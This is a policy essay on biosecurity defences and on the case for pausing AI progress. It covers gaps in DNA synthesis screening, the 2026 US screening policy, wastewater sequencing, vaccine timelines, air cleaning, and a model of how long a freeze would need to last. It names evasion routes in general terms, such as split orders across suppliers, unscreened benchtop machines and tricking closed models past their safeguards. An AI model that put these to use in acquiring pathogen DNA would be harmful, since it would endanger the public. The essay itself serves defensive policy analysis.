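Better screening software does not help if a supplier ships the order anyway. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory and ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped pieces that together were enough to reconstruct the virus's genome. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group that has had a voluntary screening protocol since 2009.

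IFP says that experts hotly debated the methods of a 2025 study of this kind, but that several unpublished studies involving industry and governments support the general conclusion that screening across the industry is inadequate. In one of their own purchases, IFP's authors had a short piece of the Ebola virus delivered to a shared office without any questions from the supplier. The unpublished studies are hard for outsiders to assess, and IFP's authors took part in one of them.

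The results for IGSC members are especially worrying because these companies had promised to screen. The published totals do not show whether the software failed to flag the pieces, staff approved them after a flag, or nobody checked the customer properly. The customer check should have been the easiest to get right, since the organisation placing the orders had no laboratory.

IFP explains the suppliers' behaviour mainly by their incentives. A supplier pays for screening and sometimes annoys a good customer by doing it, while the benefit goes to society. If someone did misuse DNA it had sold, investigators might never trace it back to the supplier. Managers also see little risk because nobody has yet built a weapon this way. A supplier that screens carefully also has to compete with others that don't spend the money.

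### Why the Institute for Progress aims for 80%

IFP argues that screening DNA orders is still useful even if one supplier does not do it. It proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines should screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

The argument is that screening can not only block an order but also deter people who fear an investigation, and can produce a report that leads the police to someone who tried to order dangerous DNA. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. In US cities that introduced LoJack, car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

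The comparison is weaker than it looks because car thieves steal repeatedly, so they eventually get caught even if few cars carry transmitters, whereas someone who needs DNA for one attack may place only a few orders. Accordingly, in IFP's own model, which it developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly only once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP treats 80% coverage as an ambitious target but says it is not a special threshold.

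The model follows an attacker through a series of steps. The attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that does not screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why coverage has this effect. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen and e the share of dangerous orders that those suppliers catch. Let r be the chance that a caught order ends the attempt for good, because the police step in or the attacker gives up. An attacker who picks suppliers at random and keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability:

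P = (1 − c·e) / (1 − c·e + c·e·r)

With e at 90%, the attacker's chances are:

| Suppliers that screen (c) | 10% of caught orders end the attempt | 50% end it | 90% end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

In the middle column, raising coverage from 20% to 50% lowers the attacker's chance of success by 19 percentage points, and raising it from 50% to 80% lowers it by another 27. But if suppliers refuse orders and nobody follows up, an attacker can keep trying and still has an 80% chance of success even at 80% coverage. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass warnings to law enforcement, which, on these numbers, matter about as much as coverage.

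The table assumes that the attacker cannot tell which suppliers screen. An attacker who could identify one that does not would order from it, and 80% coverage would offer no protection. IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen. The new US policy nevertheless creates one, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, because federally funded buyers need to know which suppliers they may use. The list narrows an attacker's search for a supplier that does not screen, although a supplier missing from it might still screen.

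Coverage also depends heavily on China, according to IFP's figures. Mandatory screening in the United States and the EU would cover only about 36% of suppliers of gene-length DNA, well below the level needed for large benefits in the model. Adding China would bring the total to 69%. To reach 80%, about a third of the suppliers in the rest of the world would also have to screen. Some suppliers, including leading Chinese companies, already screen voluntarily, which increases coverage, but they remain free to stop.

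### The US policy of November 2026

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe US screening since the 2002 poliovirus experiment as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but a supplier's own statement was enough to show that it did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

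The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
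- check who their customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with disguised orders. These tests address the main weakness of the old framework. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

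The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. Even then it will not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that sell both to these customers and to those the policy covers may screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to change. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

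*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article about *Science* magazine's coverage of the new US rules, reports that scientists welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but objects that it covers only federally funded researchers. He hopes suppliers will respond by screening all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA.

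### Short pieces, split orders and machines already in use

Esvelt also criticises the 50-nucleotide limit, because someone could spread an order for many short pieces across several suppliers. IFP says that SecureDNA, a free system, can already screen pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. But up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make whole genes, so many more companies would have to screen their orders.

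A supplier cannot recognise a split order if its own share looks harmless. Suppliers would have to compare orders through a clearinghouse, and early work on one has begun. The clearinghouse would have to combine information from competitors without exposing their customers' research, some of which is commercially secret. A better AI model could help find split orders, but only after the companies had agreed to share the data.

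A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. Under the new policy, a synthesiser sold to a federally funded laboratory must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it, so many machines without these controls will stay in use.

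Few of these machines can yet replace a commercial supplier of long, accurate genes, and IFP thinks few are in use. It expects them to spread and to make longer sequences. Manufacturers could build screening into new models far more easily than add it to thousands of machines they have already sold. Yet in November 2026, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines.

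### Pending laws in the United States and abroad

Only Congress can extend the US rules to every buyer. As of December 2026, two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whoever the customer is. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening services against AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. If the current bills have not passed by then, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

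The industry is not the main obstacle to mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American synthetic DNA companies were among those who signed a June 2026 open letter asking Congress to require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would impose the same costs on competitors of suppliers that already screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees congressional gridlock as one of the main difficulties, along with the risk that the industry gains too much influence over the rules.

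Other governments are moving in the same direction. By June 2026, the EU had included screening in its Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly reduces regulation. The UK had named mandatory screening as a priority, and New Zealand had introduced legislation. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost, or a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Such an estimate depends heavily on how likely a deliberate pandemic is, which nobody can measure well.

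US rules may also have some effect abroad. Hopkins expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants. This pressure affects only companies with American customers who depend on federal money, so it would not affect a small supplier that sells only in its own country.

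### Routes that avoid DNA suppliers

Gronvall's broader criticism is that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other ways to make a dangerous pathogen, such as altering existing DNA. IFP agrees that live pathogens are comparably important to secure, because someone who has one can modify it instead of building a whole genome. Sentinel Bio has therefore started a programme covering live pathogens, automated laboratories, and contract laboratories, which do experiments for customers. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening might one day protect less than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

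Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She also wants more money for vaccine research, hospital emergency preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or human-caused.

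## Could outbreaks be detected and contained sooner?

Health agencies could detect many outbreaks weeks earlier with existing sequencing machines, but few pay to use them at scale. Vaccines are harder to speed up because trials, production and delivery take most of the time, and AI shortens these steps only a little. A lack of money therefore holds these defences back more than a freeze would.

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is now testing detection and containment. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire virus that caused the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. A licensed vaccine exists for Zaire virus but not for Bundibugyo. The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026, and by 29 November it had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*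 (2026). Ebola outbreaks start naturally, but health workers would need many of the same tools against a deliberate outbreak.

### How sequencing can find an unknown virus

Laboratories usually look for a virus with a PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is simple and cheap, but it finds only the pathogens it was designed to detect. In untargeted (metagenomic) sequencing, a laboratory breaks up all the DNA and RNA in a sample and reads the fragments, which software then compares with databases of known organisms. This method can reveal many or all of the pathogens in a sample, potentially including new and engineered ones (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026). It used to be much slower and more expensive than PCR, but the cost has fallen.

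Cooke, in *Preparing for the unknown*, reports that some hospitals have recently started to use untargeted sequencing on samples from patients, for example to find out why travellers returning to the UK have a fever. Wastewater covers far more people, since one sample from a treatment plant can contain traces of viruses from a whole city. But almost all the genetic material in the sample comes from other organisms, so the laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to find a few from a rare virus.

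### How many people must be infected before an alarm

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated how much sequencing an alarm requires. They combined data from four wastewater studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus at the time. In their main cost estimates, a laboratory raises the alarm after it has seen 100 reads from the virus. For an outbreak that doubles every week, the number of reads it needs per week is roughly:

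n = T / RA

T is the number of reads that triggers the alarm, and RA is the share of all reads that comes from the virus when a given percentage of people catch it in a week. In one of the studies, about one read in 4 million would come from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, if 1% of people caught it that week. The laboratory would need about 430 million reads a week to see 100 from the virus, and about 43 billion to raise the alarm when only 0.01% of people had caught it.

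The estimated cost per year at a single site depends heavily on the virus and on which study's data the estimate uses:

| Type of virus and method | Alarm after 1% of people have caught it | Alarm after 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, with enrichment (two studies only) | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

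Norovirus is easier to find because it spreads mainly through faeces. Enrichment uses probes that pull out fragments of viruses on a prepared list. It greatly reduces the cost of detecting those viruses, but it may make the test less sensitive to unexpected ones.

An earlier alarm is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. In a city of a million people, an alarm that sounds when an outbreak has reached 0.01% of people instead of 1% catches it at 100 people instead of 10,000, about 6.6 doublings sooner. That gives the city about 46 more days if the outbreak doubles every week, or about 20 if it doubles every three days. On the most favourable data for untargeted sequencing, the yearly cost would rise from $144,000 to $1.98 million, or about $280,000 a year for each doubling saved. On the least favourable data, the earlier alarm would be unaffordable.

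Grimm and colleagues suspect that much of this variation comes from laboratory methods and from the sewers themselves, where rainwater can dilute the sample. Better methods could therefore save a lot of money. The percentages apply only to people whose wastewater the site collects, so a country with few sites might not detect an outbreak until it reaches one of them.

Some of the time gained is lost while samples are shipped to the laboratory and processed. SecureBio (2026) runs CASPER, a US wastewater network, with several partners. Its fastest alert so far, for measles in a sample taken on 9 March, came seven days after collection. If an outbreak doubles every three days, it grows fivefold in a week, so an alert from a sample taken when there were 100 infections would arrive when there were about 500. SecureBio thinks it could cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with much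 more investment, which it is trying to raise.

CASPER once detected measles in an area of more than a million people with a single known case, but SecureBio points out that nobody has checked how many cases the network missed elsewhere. Some respiratory viruses leave very little trace in wastewater but are easy to find in an infected person's nose. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* describes a programme in Boston that collects nasal swabs for this reason. The programme had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

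### What current programmes cover

England's wastewater monitoring programme covers about 25 million people. The next phase will cost £3 million, according to the UK Health Security Agency's article *Sewage detectives* (2026). The cost is low partly because the programme uses sampling sites the government had already set up to look for polio. For now it mostly tests for familiar viruses such as flu and norovirus, with untargeted sequencing alongside. The agency still has to check how reliable the new methods are before it uses the results more widely.

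The US government's wastewater system covers more than 100 million people, but it was funded only for targeted tests when Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposed a national system of untargeted sequencing. The proposed system would cost up to $100 million a year. The largest share, $44 million, would pay for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, which Grimm's simulations suggest could detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Sequencing wastewater from aircraft at six airports would cost $10 million and could detect the virus before 0.04% had caught it. Both results are simulated, and nobody has built the system. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* gives the lack of evidence on cost and performance as one reason governments invest so little in detection.

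Real trials at airports have had mixed results. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports on air samples collected from October 2023 to August 2024. PCR found SARS-CoV-2 in 98.3% of them and influenza A in 17.2%. The influenza A results rose and fell with national flu cases, but the SARS-CoV-2 results were not significantly correlated with other measures. Air sampling may therefore work better for some viruses than for others.

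Biobot, a company that tests wastewater, ran a larger trial during the 2026 World Cup, sampling weekly at 14 sites that served about 14 million people (Matus and Harrison, 2026, *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*). Its enrichment panel targeted more than 3,000 known viruses, so it could have missed a truly new one. Biobot found no Ebola, but it repeatedly found rubella at one site. The amount stayed flat, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratories. A nearby facility made rubella products, so the virus probably came from there. Biobot could not confirm this because nobody had validated a PCR test for rubella in wastewater.

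This was a useful accident, because a system that can recognise a laboratory strain might also detect a deliberate release. It also shows that after an untargeted alarm, officials need a second, targeted test before they can be confident enough to act. Such tests take time to develop for a new virus, and SecureBio is discussing how to develop them faster.

### What AI adds to detection

AI has already saved labour in this work. CASPER's software flags a small fraction of its reads for experts to check, but as the network grew, the experts could no longer keep up. SecureBio now gives the flagged reads to frontier models, along with a standard search tool and written criteria, and the models handle the clear cases. SecureBio says this has reduced the experts' workload by about 80%, but that figure doesn't show how often a model dismisses a read that matters.

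The larger role Grimm proposes for AI has not been built yet. One model would learn what normal samples look like and pick out a few hundred unusual fragments from billions. A second would predict the shapes of the proteins those fragments encode, and an AI agent would investigate matches, such as a protein resembling the one flu viruses use to infect cells. A freeze might delay the best versions of these tools, particularly for detecting engineered viruses that look unfamiliar. But developers first need a large supply of sequencing data to train and test them, and governments could pay to collect that data during a freeze.

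For now, too little money, too few sampling sites and laboratory delays limit detection more than AI capability does. With existing AI models, England could extend untargeted sequencing to more towns, and the United States could start a national programme.

### Vaccines and the 100-day goal

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants safe and effective vaccines to be available within 100 days of a pandemic threat, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission in *Building Crisis-Ready Coalitions* (2026). The Bundibugyo outbreak is a hard test of that goal because no vaccine for the virus was ready.

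*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) is CEPI's own account of the first 100 days after the international emergency declaration. The later dates come from CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

| Step | What happened in 2026 | How much AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
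| Choose and design a vaccine | CEPI funded three vaccines within two weeks of the declaration | A lot, but this step is already short |
| Make the first batch | The Serum Institute of India needed 14 days for the active ingredient | Slightly |
| Begin safety trials | First volunteers 80 days after the first reported case | Some of the preparation |
| Begin an efficacy trial | 30 November, 199 days after the DRC declared the outbreak | Some of the preparation |
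| Approve and deliver | Not reached by 30 November | Paperwork and planning, but not the physical work |

The estimates of what AI could do are rough, but the dates show that design was almost certainly not the main delay. The same was true of COVID-19. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so instant design would have saved only those two days. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later.

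Trials take longer because their speed depends on people's bodies and the course of the outbreak. In the DRC, researchers vaccinate people who have been in contact with a confirmed case, then wait to see who falls ill. Ebola symptoms can take three weeks to appear, and the researchers need enough cases to tell whether the vaccine works. AI could help them find contacts, design the trial and analyse the results, but it cannot speed up the immune response.

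Organising a trial also takes time. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced on 4 November that experts had recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to the trial. It took another 26 days for the first volunteer to receive one of them, almost twice as long as the Serum Institute took to make the first active ingredient. By then the institute had made about 620,000 doses, for trials and for wider use if the vaccine works.

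AI design could save much more time if it produced vaccines before an outbreak. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* describes how researchers at the University of Cambridge attempted this. They used AI to compare many viruses from the family that includes those behind SARS and COVID-19 and find features that rarely change. A vaccine aimed at those features might also work against a relative that has not yet infected people. In the first human trial, reported in 2026, the vaccine was safe and produced antibodies that recognised several of the viruses. But the immune response was modest, and nobody yet knows whether the vaccine prevents infection.

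A freeze could hurt defenders most in the search for broad vaccines. If it covered biological design tools, researchers would have to work with the tools they already had. They could still test the designs those tools had produced, which would take years in any case. A freeze on general models alone would do less harm to this work.

Drugs have similar limits. AI can suggest a new molecule or antibody, but researchers must still make it, check that it is not poisonous and test it on patients. No AI-designed drug seems to have proved effective in an outbreak so far. Existing drugs can be put to use much sooner if somebody is ready to test them. In March 2020 British researchers began a large trial of existing drugs in hospital patients with COVID-19. By mid-June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. AI might have suggested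 good candidates for that trial, but the trial was fast mainly because it had a simple design and a national health service that could enrol thousands of patients.

Governments could build more trial networks and factories during a freeze, and regulators could agree in advance on the evidence they will need. CEPI had done some of this before the Bundibugyo outbreak, and within three days of the emergency declaration it activated six networks it had already set up, including ones for laboratories, manufacturing and regulation. Even so, volunteers did not get the first doses until day 80, when a vaccine on schedule for the 100-day goal would have been almost ready for general use.

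### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Respirators and air cleaning can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen. A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. An N95, the common disposable type, stops at least 95% of the test particles that are hardest to catch. Some respirators have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, so a nurse or power-station worker can reuse one for years.

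Indoor air can be made safer in three main ways. Ventilation replaces it with outdoor air, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate pathogens in it. A standard formula, the Wells-Riley equation, gives the chance that someone in a shared room becomes infected:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is how much infectious material each gives off per hour, p is how fast an exposed person breathes, t is how long that person stays in the room, and Q is the supply of clean air. Suppose a worker has a 20% chance of infection during a shift. With five times as much clean air, the chance falls to about 4.4%. A respirator that cuts what the worker inhales by 90% lowers it from 20% to about 2.2%, and both together lower it to less than 0.5%.

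The formula assumes that the air in the room is well mixed, so it underestimates the risk to someone standing close to an infectious person. Cleaner air would also do little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids. Health workers need gloves, gowns and training to protect themselves from it.

For an airborne pandemic, though, these measures have an advantage over detection and vaccines, because a filter catches particles by their size and movement, whatever genes the virus inside them carries. If an attacker used AI to redesign a virus to escape a vaccine or a DNA screener, those changes would not help it get through a filter. A more contagious virus would require cleaner air or better masks, but not a new countermeasure. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, measures that together cut transmission by more than half would make the outbreak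 shrink.

AI seems to have contributed little to respirators and air cleaners so far, at least in ways that anyone has measured in 2025 or 2026. It could help engineers find better filter materials or decide where in a building to put air cleaners, but the main obstacles are supplying the equipment and getting people to use it. During the first months of COVID-19, many hospitals ran short of respirators because stockpiles were too small and factories could not expand fast enough. At an assumed price of $30 each, reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million, but a country would also have to fit them, store them and persuade people to wear them.

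Portable air filters can go into a classroom in a day, while new ventilation for a whole school may have to wait for the next renovation. Far-UVC lamps, which use a type of ultraviolet light that seems safer for skin and eyes, might clean the air in occupied rooms, but regulators need more evidence about long-term exposure and the ozone the lamps produce. None of this work depends on a better AI model, so a freeze would give builders and regulators time while barely slowing the work.

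### Optimists and sceptics

Some specialists think biosecurity has concentrated too much on the threat. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), the former FBI biosecurity official Edward You argues that AI's potential to provide solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) want the United States to build up detection, response and recovery, because an attack is less attractive if the target can withstand it. This may deter a government more than a terrorist who does not care about the result, but the preparations would save lives in either case.

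Lurie and Kelland, who both work at CEPI, believe the 100-day goal is within reach and the necessary science already exists. They describe real progress since the West African epidemic. WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after hearing of the first Bundibugyo cases, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic. The time from the first reported case to the first vaccine volunteer fell by more than half, even though researchers in the earlier epidemic had already begun work on a vaccine.

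Yet the Bundibugyo outbreak became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Lurie and Kelland themselves say that case reporting and contact tracing in the DRC were too weak to support a vaccine campaign. At day 100, CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. Ethiopia, Norway and the UK pledged a total of $240 million in September (CEPI, 2026), but that money is for CEPI's general five-year plan, which starts in 2027.

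Sceptics also doubt that earlier alarms will lead to earlier action. Another paper from the Center for Health Security (2026) warns that without trained staff and agreed response plans, new detection technology could become "an expensive data generator". At the World Cup, for example, Biobot reported worrying findings to its partners in under 12 hours on average, but health departments then asked how sure they could be of a faint signal and what they should tell the public. Matus and Harrison now think response needs more investment than sequencing does.

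The sceptics have the stronger evidence, because the DRC outbreak tested the whole response, while most of the optimists' case rests on parts of it. But the sceptics' objections are about money, staff and planning, which governments could improve with the AI models they have. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about 25-fold if officials take two weeks to act on an alarm. Health departments could agree now on which signals justify a second test, a public warning or the release of stored respirators, and rehearse those decisions.

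## How long would a freeze have to last in each field?

A freeze would have to last about as long as the gap between the day attackers get a capability and the day defenders are ready for it. For a browser that updates itself, that gap is close to zero. For industrial equipment it may be a few years, and some old devices will never be safe. In biology, suppliers could probably get good at screening DNA orders within a couple of years, but nobody can say when vaccines against whole families of viruses will exist.

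### A simple timing model

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose developers reach a new level of AI capability every D months. Attackers get each level after the diffusion lag, L, and defenders have protection against it after the adaptation time, A. If A is longer than L, each level has a dangerous period of A − L months, when attackers can use it and defenders are not ready. The number of levels in their dangerous period at any one time is about:

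(A − L) / D

If A = 18, L = 6 and D = 4, each level is dangerous for 12 months, and three levels are dangerous at once. The table shows what happens if a freeze begins just after a release in month 0.

| Release | Attackers get it | Defenders are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Month −16 | Month −10 | Month 2 |
| Month −12 | Month −6 | Month 6 |
| Month −8 | Month −2 | Month 10 |
| Month −4 | Month 2 | Month 14 |
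| Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 18 |

When the freeze begins, three capability levels are dangerous: those from months −16, −12 and −8. In month 2 defenders finish with the oldest, but attackers get the level from month −4. In month 6 defenders finish with another level and attackers get another. The number of dangerous levels therefore stays at three until month 10, when it falls to two. It falls to one in month 14 and to zero in month 18. A government that judged the freeze after six months would see no improvement and might end it too early.

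The freeze itself could be shorter than 18 months. If developers release the next level in month 12, attackers get it in month 18, just as defenders finish with the last of the old levels. The shortest freeze that clears the backlog is therefore A − L, or 12 months.

But the backlog would soon return. If new levels again arrived every four months, three would be dangerous at once by month 26. To prevent this, defenders would have to use the freeze to shorten A, or developers would have to release new levels more slowly after it. With one new level a year, the kind of slower pace Amodei wants, only one would be dangerous at a time.

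A freeze could also end badly if companies kept doing research in private and released three levels of progress at once in month 12. All three levels would then be dangerous from month 18 to month 30. Defenders would have gained a quiet period, but they would then face as many threats at once as before.

How long a freeze must last also depends on the kind of freeze. In a leaders-only freeze, attackers still get the two newest levels in months 2 and 6. If a worldwide freeze stopped those two levels from spreading, the last dangerous period would end in month 10. One stolen copy, or one company that published its weights, would undo this gain.

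Real capabilities do not arrive in neat steps, and A differs greatly between a bank and a village school. A also depends on D, because the same people often have to deal with every level. Suppose each level takes a security team six months of work and a new one arrives every four months. After two years the team has received 36 months of work and done 24, so it is a year behind and the gap is growing. A has no fixed value for this team while progress continues at that pace. A one-year freeze at that point would let the team catch up.

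### Which defences could be ready in time

Nobody has measured A for industrial equipment, DNA screening or vaccines. The values below, in months, are guesses that show how much the required length of a freeze varies from one defence to another. Only the six-month lag for hacking and the short adaptation time for self-updating software have some support from measurements.

| Defence | L | A | Shortest freeze that clears the backlog |
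|---|---|---|---|
| Software that its maker updates | 6 | 3 | None needed |
| The same, if attackers get past a closed model's safeguards | 1 | 3 | 2 months |
| Industrial equipment, if owners replace it | 6 | 36 | 30 months |
| Industrial equipment, if owners isolate it from other networks | 6 | 9 | 3 months |
| Equipment that owners can neither repair nor isolate | 6 | No end | No freeze is long enough |
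| DNA screening by suppliers that must screen by law | 6 | 24 | 18 months |
| DNA screening by suppliers that choose not to | 6 | No end | No freeze is long enough |
| A broad vaccine against a family of viruses | 12 | 120 | 108 months |

A company that runs its own software needs no freeze if it searches its code with each new model as soon as the model exists, since it can finish before attackers get the capability. Its problem is attackers who trick a closed model into helping them, in which case L may be only a few weeks.

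For industrial equipment, the choice of defence matters more than the length of the freeze. An owner needs a freeze of two and a half years to wait for the next generation of machines, but only three months to move the old machines onto a separate network. Isolation is a weaker protection, since someone can still carry an infected laptop into the plant.

For DNA screening, A depends mostly on law. Developers can patch the software fairly quickly, but the new US policy does not come fully into force until October 2027 and leaves out private buyers. L is also uncertain. If the developer of a biological design tool publishes it on the day it is finished, L is zero, and the shortest freeze for suppliers under a legal duty rises from 18 months to 24. That freeze would have to cover design tools as well as general models.

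Vaccines fit the timing model poorly. Work on a vaccine for a particular engineered virus starts only after an outbreak begins, with or without a freeze. Developers can work on broad vaccines in advance, but a nine-year freeze is hard to imagine, and ten years of work would not be enough for some viruses.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Developers and governments could also make better use of the lag they already have. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls this diffusion lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

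Toner argues that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any given level of capability falls fast. Rules about the frontier therefore apply to a few large developers, who are fairly easy to find, but rules meant to keep a fixed capability away from terrorists apply to more people every year.

Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner concludes that trying to permanently prevent dangerous AI from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive.

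A freeze caps AI capability at a fixed level, so a long freeze becomes harder to enforce as training to that level gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that training an image recognition model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If costs fell as quickly for a model that took $1 billion to train, someone could match it four years later for $5 million. Training costs for large language models may not follow the same pattern, but a one-year freeze would be easier to enforce than a nine-year one.

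Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping the newest models closed. Researchers can predict dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders start work before the model exists. Toner's example is trials that measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

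In the illustration with A = 18 and L = 6, six months of extra delay raises L to 12, and a forecast that lets defenders start six months early cuts A to 12. Either change halves the dangerous period to six months. But only the early start lets defenders finish with the last level 12 months after a freeze begins instead of 18.

Much of what Toner would do with the buffer requires no advanced AI. Toner's examples, offered as a sketch and not as expert advice, include helping infrastructure owners rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Toner also wants companies to build each new model's abilities into widely used security products before attackers get the same abilities.

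Toner does not propose a freeze, but one of the essay's caveats supports slower progress. Toner would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Toner also notes that someone might invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which could happen even during a freeze. In the timing model, that would count as a new level with no lag.

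In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their open letter calls this period the "defenders' window", Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Some signatories sell the models that create the threat, and some sell protection against it. Still, a window of months roughly matches the measured lags. It is long enough to change settings and separate networks, but far too short for a hospital to replace its scanners.

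### Would a freeze end the defenders' head start?

Defenders now often have a better model than attackers, and a freeze could take this lead away. *Increased Compute Efficiency* explains why the lead normally lasts. Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of capability, but it also lets the richest developers reach a higher level for the same money.

In a leaders-only freeze, only the first of these effects continues. After about six months, attackers have a model as good as the defenders' best, and they keep it for as long as the freeze lasts.

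The lead that defenders would lose can be large. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models tried to write exploits for flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. For a while, the companies that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing could test their software with a far better tool than most attackers had.

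A freeze would also deprive defenders of better tools. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, as fuzzers did. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a basic defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could gain in the short run and that the transition may be "tumultuous". If better models would end the transition, a freeze would prolong it.

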